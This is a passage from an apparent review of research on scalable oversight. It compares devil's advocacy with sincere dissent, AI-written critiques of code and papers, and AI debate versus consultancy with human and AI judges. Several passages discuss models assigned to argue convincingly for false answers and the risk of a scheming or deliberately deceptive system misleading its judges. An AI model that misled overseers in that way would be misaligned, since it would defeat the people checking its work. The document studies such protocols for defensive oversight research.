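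In the first experiment, which Nemeth began in 1998, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for a victim in a personal injury case, choosing from eight bands that ran from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Everyone initially favoured less than $150,000. Each participant then read arguments that seemed to come from the others, but Nemeth's team had written them all in advance. In two of the conditions, one supposed group member made the same arguments for high compensation. Participants in one of these conditions believed that this was the person's real opinion, while those in the other believed that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate.

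Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed more thoughts of their own, as opposed to paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides more evenly. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending the position they already held, although the technique is meant to make people question their views.

One explanation is that sincere dissent carries information. Someone who has looked at the same case and reached a different conclusion gives the group a reason to think again, whereas a devil's advocate would have objected to any conclusion. An experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) casts doubt on this explanation. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed in the same scripted objections every time. The researchers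 compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it.

Only sincere dissent led participants to propose more and better solutions. All three kinds of devil's advocate did about equally badly, including the one who was known to believe the objections. That advocate gave the group the same information as a sincere dissenter and differed only in having been asked to speak by an experimenter, so information alone doesn't explain the results. Nemeth's explanation is that people treat an argument differently once they know it is part of a role, partly because there is no point in trying to change the mind of someone who is acting.

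The practical lesson is less clear than Nemeth's conclusion that sincere dissent "won hands down". Her experiments measured how people thought and how many solutions they offered, which doesn't show whether they would have caught a mistake. A firm also can't order its employees to disagree sincerely. Simko doubted that planners would willingly attack a plan that top management seemed to like, but a formal role at least gives someone permission to object.

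Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey tested real disagreement and devil's advocacy in the same experiment in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002). They first asked 201 employees and managers which of several alternatives they preferred, then formed groups of three in which either everyone agreed or one member disagreed with the other two. Some of the groups used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement was better than devil's advocacy at preventing groups from looking mainly for information that supported the alternative they already favoured. Confidence seems to have been part of the reason, which is plausible, since people who are less sure of a choice have more reason to look for evidence against it.

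*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) used a similar design to study why groups keep putting money into a failing course of action. Participants first said individually how they would divide money between two alternatives, then made a series of decisions in groups of three. Commitment to the losing course fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate, which is a reason to combine the two. Perhaps a group with no real disagreement treats the devil's advocate as a formality, while a member who does disagree may say little until a procedure invites objections.

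In Simko's experiment on "dialectical exchange", two subgroups each wrote a plan and then swapped, so that each had to argue for the other's. These groups performed about as well as groups using ordinary dialectical inquiry, and they reported significantly less conflict. This makes it harder to say where sincerity matters, since the subgroups did not defend their own plans. They had, however, formed their own views before the swap, so it may be enough that people have really worked out different answers, even if they don't argue for their own.

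Assigned dissent can also help by bringing out facts. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013, *Uncovering hidden profiles*) gave each team member a clue that nobody else had, so the team could identify the best option only by combining the clues. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed the problem freely, though they also had more personal friction. In Nemeth's experiments, the script fixed what the dissenter could say, so a devil's advocate could not draw out anything new.

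Experimenters studying AI oversight often assign debaters a side. If the judge knows that a critic had to object, an objection meant to make the judge reconsider may be much less persuasive. The effect should be much smaller for an objection the judge can check, such as an input list on which a program fails.

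## How AI-written critiques help people find errors

Developers usually design AI critics to produce objections of this checkable kind. The critic quotes a passage from the answer and explains what is wrong with it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. ChatGPT had to write a function that opens a file only if the file is inside a folder called /safedir. Its program checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir". The critic, a model called CriticGPT, quoted that line and warned that someone could get around the check by giving another folder a similar name. The path to a folder called /safedir2 also begins with "/safedir", so a reader who would never have thought of the trick can confirm it in seconds.

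A critique saves the reader less work when the fault isn't in one place. Some bugs, for example, come from the way several parts of a program interact. If a summary leaves out something important, every sentence in it may still be true, so the reader has to go back to the original text. For some tasks, a critique may save no work at all. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, point out that judging a plan to solve climate change may depend on hard economic questions, which may in turn depend on climate predictions.

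### Training a critic

The simplest way to train a critic is to have it imitate people. Saunders and colleagues, also at OpenAI, paid workers to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, judge whether summaries had flaws, write critiques of those flaws, and mark whether other critiques were valid and helpful. In one example, a critique corrects a summary that sets a story in a medieval kingdom when the setting is a video game. The researchers trained a single model on all these tasks so that any information it had about mistakes when writing a summary would also be available when critiquing it. They repeated the process in rounds, using the latest model's summaries and critiques as new material.

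A critic trained this way is unlikely to make an objection that none of the workers would have made. Reinforcement learning can improve the critic beyond this limit, because people only have to rate critiques instead of writing them. But people can't reward a critic for finding a bug they can't see themselves.

McAleese and colleagues had contractors plant subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug. The contractors tried to choose bugs that an existing critic model missed in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug a good critique should mention. A reward model learned to predict these ratings, and the critic learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests, probably because contractors agreed less about which critiques were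 good when they had no known bug to look for.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) instead selects critiques by the revisions that follow them. A weaker model criticises a stronger model's answer, and the stronger model revises it. The method keeps a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct and the critique also passes a check for relevance and usefulness. The relevance and usefulness check is necessary because a strong model may correct its answer after reading a vague critique unrelated to the mistake. Checking the revised answer requires a known correct answer, which a judge of difficult work doesn't have.

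### Producing, telling and explaining

A model might be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to say why. Saunders and colleagues measured this by comparing three abilities: producing an answer, telling whether an answer is flawed, and explaining the flaw. To put them on the same scale, they had the model write two answers to each question and looked at the quality of the one they kept:

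- For producing, they took an answer at random, which gives the model's average quality.
- For telling, they kept the answer that the model rated as less likely to be flawed.
- For explaining, the model criticised both answers, a person judged the critiques, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious valid criticism.

Suppose the average answer scores 5.0 out of 7, answers chosen by the model's own quality judgments score 5.4, and answers chosen using its critiques score 5.2. The 0.2-point difference reflects information about quality in the model's judgments that its critiques do not convey.

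In summarising and a type of logic puzzle, Saunders and colleagues found that models were better at telling whether an answer was flawed than at explaining the flaw. The reverse was true for reading comprehension and addition problems. For summaries, the gap stayed about the same as models got larger, so there was no sign that scale alone would close it. These were 2022 models trained only by imitation, and the size of the gap may be quite different now.

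Some of the gap may be harmless. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise the writing style of a worker who tends to write poor summaries, and guess that a summary is flawed without finding an error in it. But the gap would also appear if the model detected a real mistake and didn't mention it. A developer could show the judge the model's estimate that an answer is flawed, but without a reason, the judge would still have to search the whole answer.

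### The first tests with human reviewers

In Saunders and colleagues' main experiment, paid workers listed as many flaws as they could find in a summary. Half of the workers also saw eight critiques from the model. The model had written some of the summaries, and people had written the rest and deliberately hidden a flaw in some of them.

Workers who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. For summaries by the model, the share in which they found at least one flaw rose from 54% to 78%, and the average rating they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. These numbers could partly reflect workers accepting bad criticisms, so the hidden flaws are a better test. Workers found them 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it, but they still missed more than half.

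The people who had hidden the flaws also judged whether each criticism was valid. They accepted 71% of the criticisms from workers who saw AI-written critiques and 73% from workers who did not, so the proportion of invalid criticisms hardly changed. But workers who saw the critiques wrote more criticisms overall. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.4. Most of the additional flaws they found were minor.

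McAleese and colleagues studied a more realistic task, reviewing Python code that ChatGPT had written for users. Their human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. Other contractors then compared human and AI critiques without knowing which was which. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time when the code contained a planted bug, and 63% of the time when the bug was ChatGPT's own mistake.

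The second figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use, because CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs, which were also more severe and harder for people to find than the natural ones. But the natural bugs were also a selected group, because a person had already noticed each of them.

Some reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them. Their critiques were more thorough than those of people working alone and about as thorough as CriticGPT's own. They included fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those of people working alone. The reviewers often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added new ones, so they were mainly filtering the problems it had found.

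In another test, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, much of it not code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor read the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of critiques, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and a critique can also persuade people of a problem that isn't there. Still, the result suggests that contractors working without critiques were giving high ratings to a fair number of bad answers.

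### Real flaws and invented ones

A critic can catch more flaws just by making more comments. Suppose the comments are independent, and each has a 20% chance of naming an answer's one real flaw and a 10% chance of inventing a flaw. A critique with n comments then has a 1 − 0.8ⁿ chance of naming the real flaw and a 1 − 0.9ⁿ chance of containing at least one invented flaw.

| Comments in the critique | Chance of naming the real flaw | Chance of inventing at least one |
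|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 4 | 59% | 34% |
| 8 | 83% | 57% |

Real comments are not independent, but McAleese and colleagues found the same pattern. Critics that reported more nonexistent bugs also caught more real ones. The trade-off is worse when the answer is correct, because a longer critique can then add only false or trivial objections.

CriticGPT has a setting for choosing a point on this trade-off. The system generates 28 possible critiques of an answer and picks the one with the highest total:

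total = reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also invent more. The researchers mostly used a setting that produced about four comments. They did not know which setting would be best for training, because testing each one would have meant repeating the whole training process. They also did not test whether a model trained on ratings from people with a critic turns out better than one trained on ordinary ratings. If accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a correct one, a fairly long critique seems worth the extra invented bugs, as long as the person checks each comment.

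To measure the trade-off, researchers have to know what is really wrong with each answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, put together five sets of long answers for this purpose:

| Subject | Size | Source of the flawed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, science, engineering and finance | 95 questions | A model added errors to expert solutions, and the researchers revised them |
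| Medical exam questions | 319 questions | GPT-4's own mistakes |
| Law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | 452 arguments | Models argued for both answers to each question |
| Graduate-level science | 191 questions | A model drafted deceptive solutions, and experts made most of them subtler |
| Programming | 648 problems | GPT-4 added bugs, and tests confirmed them |

Experts marked or described the errors, so a researcher can check whether a critic found the real flaw or only guessed that there was one. The programming set includes 648 arguments from GPT-4, one for the correct verdict on each program, and expert reviewers found problems with 323 of them. A test that scored only the verdicts would have marked all 648 as correct. GPT-4 is now an old model, but such a test would have the same flaw with a newer one.

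Expert annotations aren't perfectly reliable either. Two clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question, and for 97 of the 319, neither chose the official answer. In the surgery arguments, 1,077 sentences drew an objection from at least one reviewer, but only 598 of them drew one from both. So experts may disagree about some of the flaws that a critic appears to invent.

### AI reviews of research papers

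Scientific papers are a harder test, and critics have improved a lot since CriticGPT. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' human referees, and the rest from three AI models that could read the papers' files, run code and search the web. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

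| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human referee | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human referee | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than each paper's best referee, but their correct points were more significant. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored clearly higher than the best referee, and the other two models scored about the same as the referee. Newer models have since replaced all three, so current critics are probably better.

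The AI reviewers could make at most five points per paper, while human reviews averaged almost nine. This limit seems more likely to have helped the AI reviewers on these measures, because they could leave out doubtful points, than to have made the test stricter for them, as Kim and colleagues believe. The scientists' ratings are also uncertain. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they disagreed 14% of the time about whether it was correct, about as often as the scientists judged GPT-5.2's points incorrect.

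About 26% of the AI reviewers' points appeared in no human review, and 82% of those were correct. But the three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the points that human reviewers made. Human and AI reviewers seem to find different problems, which is a good reason to use both.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial at AAAI-26, an AI conference. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one labelled AI review, costing less than a dollar per paper, in addition to its human reviews. In a survey, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews better than the human ones at identifying technical errors, but more likely to exaggerate minor issues and somewhat more likely to contain errors themselves. Among the conference's reviewers and organisers, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would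 have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% reported that it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

That last figure suggests that critiques might not improve verdicts much, although the human reviewers may already have reached the right conclusion in many cases. Respondents volunteered for the survey and knew which reviews came from AI.

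The same researchers also tested their review system on 783 papers in which a model had planted an error. Another AI model judged whether each review identified the error. The system, which examined a paper in five stages and then criticised its own draft review, caught 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt. The stage devoted to a paper's significance caught 53% of the errors on that topic, but the final review mentioned only 45%. Shortening or tidying a critique can therefore remove valid criticisms along with doubtful ones.

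Authors can be good judges of AI feedback on their papers because they know their own work. Before the deadline for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Google's Paper Assistant Tool gave authors private feedback on about 4,500 papers. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that 35% of the responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix. Among those with experimental results, 31% said it had led them to run new experiments. The survey had only 869 responses, and Google researchers helped run it. But authors who spent over an hour fixing a gap had probably confirmed that it was real.

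More elaborate critics are not always more useful to people. Havranek and Irsova (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, asked the researchers who wrote 44 meta-analyses in economics to rank three AI reports on their own paper by how useful they were for improving it. One report came from a single pass by a leading model, and the other two came from tools in which several AI agents debated the paper first. All three had the same format and length, and the researchers did not know which was which.

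The authors ranked the single pass 0.66 places above one debate tool (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places above the other (0.16 to 0.95). The second tool used about thirty times as much text as the single pass. Havranek and Irsova built both debate tools and expected them to win, which makes the result more convincing. But the reports were the same length, so the debate tools could not benefit from finding more problems. The authors also ranked the reports by usefulness and did not count errors. The experiment provides little evidence about whether a person would benefit from watching a debate, since these authors saw only the final report.

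AI judges and authors ranked the reports differently. Authors who remembered the journal's own referee report usually ranked it first, while three AI judges almost always ranked it last. Gemini, whose model family had written none of the reports, would have put the more expensive debate tool first. A developer who tuned a critic to score well with AI judges could easily make it less useful to people.

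AI critiques have a less encouraging record in everyday programming. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from people. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of how developers respond to AI reviews, cites earlier work in which 60–70% of AI comments remained unresolved. These figures suggest that many comments were not worth acting on, but they don't measure how often the critics were wrong, because developers may ignore a correct comment if it is trivial or they are busy.

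### What a critique leaves undone

A valid critique can show that an answer is wrong without providing a correct one. That is enough for a judge who only has to accept or reject the answer, but someone who needs a working program also needs a repair. CriticGPT did suggest a safer way to check the folder, but confirming the fault in the original program doesn't confirm that the suggestion works. Saunders and colleagues tested whether their model could use its own critiques to improve its summaries. Revising with a critique seemed to work better than revising without one only when the model wrote several critiques and picked the best. Writing several revisions without critiques and picking the best may have worked better still.

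A critic that finds nothing provides only weak evidence that the answer is right. How weak depends on three quantities: the share of answers that are faulty (f), the share of faulty answers in which the critic finds the fault (c), and the share of sound answers to which it wrongly objects (a). The chance that an answer is faulty when the critic has no objection is

f(1 − c) / [f(1 − c) + (1 − f)(1 − a)]

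Suppose 30% of answers are faulty and the critic catches 64% of the faulty ones, the rate at which the AAAI system caught planted errors. Even if the critic never objects to a sound answer, 13% of the answers it passes will be faulty. If it objects to a fifth of the sound answers, 16% will be.

A second critic with the same catch rate would reduce the 13% to about 5% only if the two missed errors independently, and AI critics probably don't. In Kim and colleagues' study, two AI reviewers made the same criticism in about 21% of comparisons between their points, against 3% for two human referees. This overlap makes them likely to miss the same errors too. A human reviewer may therefore be a better second check than another AI model, even if the model makes fewer mistakes.

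People may also be too reassured by a search for errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had participants read long answers from GPT-4 and check them online. Afterwards, participants were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. This evidence is indirect because participants did their own research instead of reading critiques, but a critic that reports no problems could easily have the same effect. A judge would need to know how often the critic misses the kinds of errors they are worried about before relying on such a report.

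## How arguments for two rival answers affect human judges

A rival answer gives the judge a specific alternative to accept, which a critique doesn't have to do. The opponent defending it also has a reason to mention whatever the first side left out. Suppose the question is why a captain in a story turned his ship around. One AI system argues that he was afraid, and accurately quotes a line in which his hands shake. A critic could only object that shaking hands prove little. An opponent who argues that the captain went back for a missing crewman has to look for evidence of that, and may find the line in which he hears a distress call.

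Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems should argue for rival answers in front of a human judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that a system trained to win debates would learn to tell the truth. The first experiments with people were discouraging. Parrish and colleagues reported two in 2022, in *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and *Two-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*.

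### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let debates run for longer and used a hidden-information setting, in which the debaters could read a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters but the judge could not. Most readers got each question wrong when they had 45 seconds to look at the story, but everyone got it right with unlimited time. Nineteen people, mostly from New York University's debating team, served as both debaters and judges. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of verified quotation.

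In the consultancy condition, the judge saw the same two answers but questioned a single person, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Consultants could write and quote twice as much per turn, so the total per round was equal.

The judge stated a probability for each answer after every round and chose when to stop. The scoring rule rewarded honest probabilities and charged for extra rounds:

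score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. One who stops at 90% after two extra rounds scores about −0.25 if right and −3.4 if wrong, so the scoring heavily penalizes overconfidence.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates also took fewer rounds, 2.7 on average compared with 4.0. The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so judges in consultancies would have scored better on average by giving both answers equal probability. The difference in accuracy only just reached significance (p = 0.04), and the researchers added consultancy partway through the project, when the mix of participants had changed.

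When GPT-4 replaced humans as debater and consultant, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Human judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less of the story and often repeated itself. As a consultant, it was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time.

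Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better debates from a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. They used best-of-N sampling, in which the model wrote 16 versions of each argument and the system kept the one that scored highest for persuasiveness. Twenty-one human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions about similar stories, and were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Letting the judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy, although it should have let them steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about.

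AI judges did worse in both formats. GPT-4-Turbo, judging without access to the story, was right in 76% of debates and 54% of consultancies.

### How the judges went wrong

Both teams reviewed the human judges' wrong verdicts and labelled the causes, allowing several per verdict. Michael and colleagues had only about 25 wrong verdicts in each format, so their percentages are rough.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Consultancy, Michael | Consultancy, Khan | Debate, Michael | Debate, Khan |
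|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer | 52% | 74% | – | – |
| Honest side used its evidence badly | 20% | 13% | 46% | 67% |
| Judge missed something important | 20% | 11% | 38% | 25% |
| Honest side did not respond to its opponent | 0% | – | 21% | 26% |

In consultancy, the judge's main problem was omission. A consultant could pick quotations that fitted the wrong answer and omit the ones that ruled it out. If the judge asked for contrary evidence and got none, the judge couldn't tell whether none existed or the consultant was hiding it.

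Debate mostly removes this problem because an opponent who has read the story can quote the missing passage. The outcome then depends on whether the debater with the correct answer finds the right passage. Khan and colleagues found that this debater often did not use a line in the story that would have settled the question, and instead quoted something weaker or repeated an old quotation. In a quarter of the wrong debate verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other. That may help explain why Parrish's very short debates did not work.

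These findings are fairly hopeful for debate, since a more capable debater should find better evidence, but a more capable opponent will also defend the wrong answer better. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were less accurate with weaker debaters, which suggests that, over the range they tested, skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest side.

### How much of the gain comes from the hidden text

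Khan and colleagues asked human judges questions about stories the judges couldn't read. The judges got 60% right when they saw only a question and its two answers, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. The 60% comes from a separate set of questions, so the comparison is rough, but about 18 of the 28 points seem to come from having any informed advocate who can quote the story, even one who argues for the wrong answer half the time, and about ten from adding an opponent.

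The quotations accounted for much of the judges' accuracy. In a survey of the human judges, 81% of those who answered said they relied mostly on quotes. Khan and colleagues also tested AI judges on transcripts with either the quotations or the arguments removed. The AI judges were less accurate with arguments alone than with both, and more accurate with quotations alone. Without verified quotations, a debater defending the wrong answer can make up a version of the story that supports it.

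In Michael and colleagues' human debates, judges saw less of the story on average than in consultancies (3.5% compared with 5.8%) but were right more often, so the amount of text revealed doesn't fully explain their accuracy. Judges may have done better partly because an opponent makes each claim more informative. If a debater says that the captain never heard the distress call and an opponent who has read the story doesn't object, the claim is probably true.

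Many oversight tasks, such as reviewing a program, have no hidden text. Kenton and colleagues found that, on tasks without hidden information, AI judges were about as accurate after a debate as when they answered the question alone.

### Unfamiliar facts and no verified quotations

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on real facts without giving the debaters a private source. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten technical developments, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and the imaging of black holes. Each pair had one true statement and one false one. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements over three rounds, using at most 100 words per turn.

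One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic passenger aircraft in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research and then decided the technology was not viable. The first debater pointed to Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976. The second replied that no one can ban something that does not functionally exist. Readers had no quotations to check and had instructions not to look anything up, so a reader who had never heard of Concorde would have to decide which of two confident accounts was invented.

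The researchers analysed 507 human decisions across five conditions. Each participant chose a statement, rated their confidence, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and then chose again. In one condition, the second choice was about a related question that the debate had not covered. The p-values below are adjusted for the number of tests.

| Condition | Right before | Right after | p-value |
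|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, majority of three people | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Debate, majority weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The number of people who changed their minds is more informative than the totals. In the debate condition, 19 of the 54 people who started with the wrong statement switched to the right one (35%), while only 4 of the 38 who started with the right statement switched to the wrong one (11%). In consultancy, 16 of 39 switched from wrong to right (41%) and 18 of 41 switched from right to wrong (44%). People changed their minds often in both conditions, but only those in debate did so more often when they were wrong than when they were right. Consultancy nonetheless raised average confidence more, from 57 to 73 out of 100,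 compared with 58 to 68 for debate.

The result is less impressive as a measure of how well people can judge. The debate group started below chance, and its final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance in a group of 92 people (95% confidence interval about 47% to 68%). The nine-point difference between the two groups' final accuracies could also be due to chance with groups this small. People who began with a false general belief about the topic improved from 20% to 44% accuracy, but were still wrong more often than right.

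Voting helped partly for a simple reason. If three people judge independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.58, this gives 62%, close to the 62.5% that Carro and colleagues found. They formed the 72 groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate. Some of these people later discussed it, but the votes were the verdicts each had given alone beforehand. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the number of correct groups from 45 to 47, too small a difference to mean much on its own. But Khan and colleagues also found that weighted voting raised the accuracy of human judges in debates, from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

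In another condition, people read a debate and then discussed it in a chat room, but the discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. For a developer with several judges, collecting separate verdicts seems a better use of the judges' time than a group discussion.

Confidence also helped show which verdicts to trust. Across Carro and colleagues' debate and discussion conditions, the verdicts people gave after reading a debate were right 61% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75. Khan and colleagues' human judges were right in 94% of the debates on which they were at least 75% confident. In both experiments, someone who kept only the confident verdicts would have needed another way to settle the rest.

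With AI judges, the results were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%, which is about chance. Some of the models could already judge most of the facts correctly, so a debate could add little and could still lead them to abandon a correct answer. Gemma may instead have been too weak to evaluate the arguments. The best current models are much stronger than any of these judges, so the exact numbers may not hold for them. Still, the experiment shows that a format that helps people may not help an AI judge.

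### Judges who already have a view

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied COVID-19, a subject on which people had strong opinions, whereas few of Carro and colleagues' participants would have cared much about exascale computing. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims were true. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources. Each format had 448 sessions.

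Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after). Among people with mainstream beliefs, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics, the gap was 4.7 points and not significant. Both groups gained about seven points from debate, and the gaps differ because consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate and the sceptics more accurate.

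Rahman and colleagues also broke down the consultancies by whether the judge and the consultant were right, which shows where the format fails.

| Consultant argued for | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| The truth | Wrong | 83 | 74.7% |
| A falsehood | Right | 140 | 49.3% |
| A falsehood | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

A consultant arguing for the correct answer persuaded three-quarters of the judges who had started out wrong, while one arguing for an incorrect answer persuaded half of those who had started out right. So the judges could tell true arguments from false ones to some extent, but a single advocate still strongly influenced them.

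AI judges did about as well as people here. GPT-4o judged 69.8% of debates correctly, and 78.5% when the researchers gave it a background and beliefs modelled on those of the human participants and showed this profile to the debaters. Every type of AI judge they tested did better with debate than with consultancy. This is more encouraging than Carro and colleagues' result, in which debate did not reliably make AI judges more accurate.

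### Assigned and chosen sides

In all of these consultancies with human judges, the experimenters assigned the answer that the consultant had to argue for. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy, so the format is not artificial in itself. It also notes, however, that the experiments in which debate won gave the consultant the wrong answer half the time. An ordinary AI system chooses its own answer, and on many questions it is right much more than half the time.

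Rahman and colleagues' figures give an idea of how much this matters. Combining the rows of the table, judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If a consultant argues for the truth in a share q of cases, the judge's accuracy is

0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)

With q at one half, the judge's accuracy is about 60%, as in the experiment. It reaches debate's 70% when q is about 0.7. If the consultant chose its own answers and was right 80% of the time, the judge's accuracy would be about 75%, higher than with debate. This calculation ignores how choosing sides would probably change the consultant's persuasiveness or how much people trusted it. But it shows that debate's lead over consultancy depends heavily on an error rate that the experimenters picked.

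Michael and colleagues chose consultancy to represent a worst case for training on human ratings, in which a model might learn to defend convincing falsehoods. A baseline in which the model is usually honest would be of little use to a developer who fears deliberate deception. But if the developer wants to know whether debate is worth the extra effort with a mostly reliable model, forced false advocacy makes consultancy look worse than it is.

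Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that letting the AI system choose its answer can work even if the system may be scheming, as long as developers train it to produce the most convincing answers and justifications it can. If true answers are generally easier to make convincing, that training should push the system towards them, whatever it would prefer to say. Khan objected that a non-expert judge who hears only one side may find either answer convincing. A model can write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. The judge might accept whichever one they read, but in a debate they would have to compare the two.

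Kenton and colleagues' results with AI judges give some support to both arguments. Judges did slightly better in consultancy than in debate when the stronger model chose the right answer, but much worse when it chose the wrong one. The value of adding an opponent therefore depends on how often the first system is wrong and how serious a mistake would be.

### No critic in the comparison

These human experiments compared two advocates with one or with none, and did not test debate against a critic. The judge could also see both answers in Michael and colleagues' and Khan and colleagues' consultancies, so the presence of a rival answer alone does not explain debate's advantage over them. Debate added someone to argue for the second answer and attack the first.

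Supporting one answer and criticizing the other are hard to separate afterwards. When the honest debater quotes the captain hearing the distress call, the quotation is evidence for one answer and against the other. A critic with access to the story might have found the same line and used it to show that fear was the wrong explanation. The debates that failed because the honest side did not respond to its opponent suggest that criticism was an important part of the benefit, but they don't show that criticism alone would have been enough.

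A proper test would keep the proposer, the judge and the hidden story the same, and vary whether the second system only attacks the proposer's answer or also defends a rival one. Without that comparison, these experiments are evidence that people judge better when someone opposes the advocate, but not that a rival answer helps more than a critique.

### When neither answer has to be right

In the experiments, one of the two answers was also always true, so judges could safely choose by elimination. This is less safe outside the laboratory, where both answers may be wrong. Michael and colleagues suspected that something like elimination explained why people did so well when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, since a clumsy lie revealed that its answer was wrong.

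Much of the work that developers want AI systems to do may have no right answer, only better and worse proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied how well people and models compare such proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 plans for AI safety experiments, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored the plans from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

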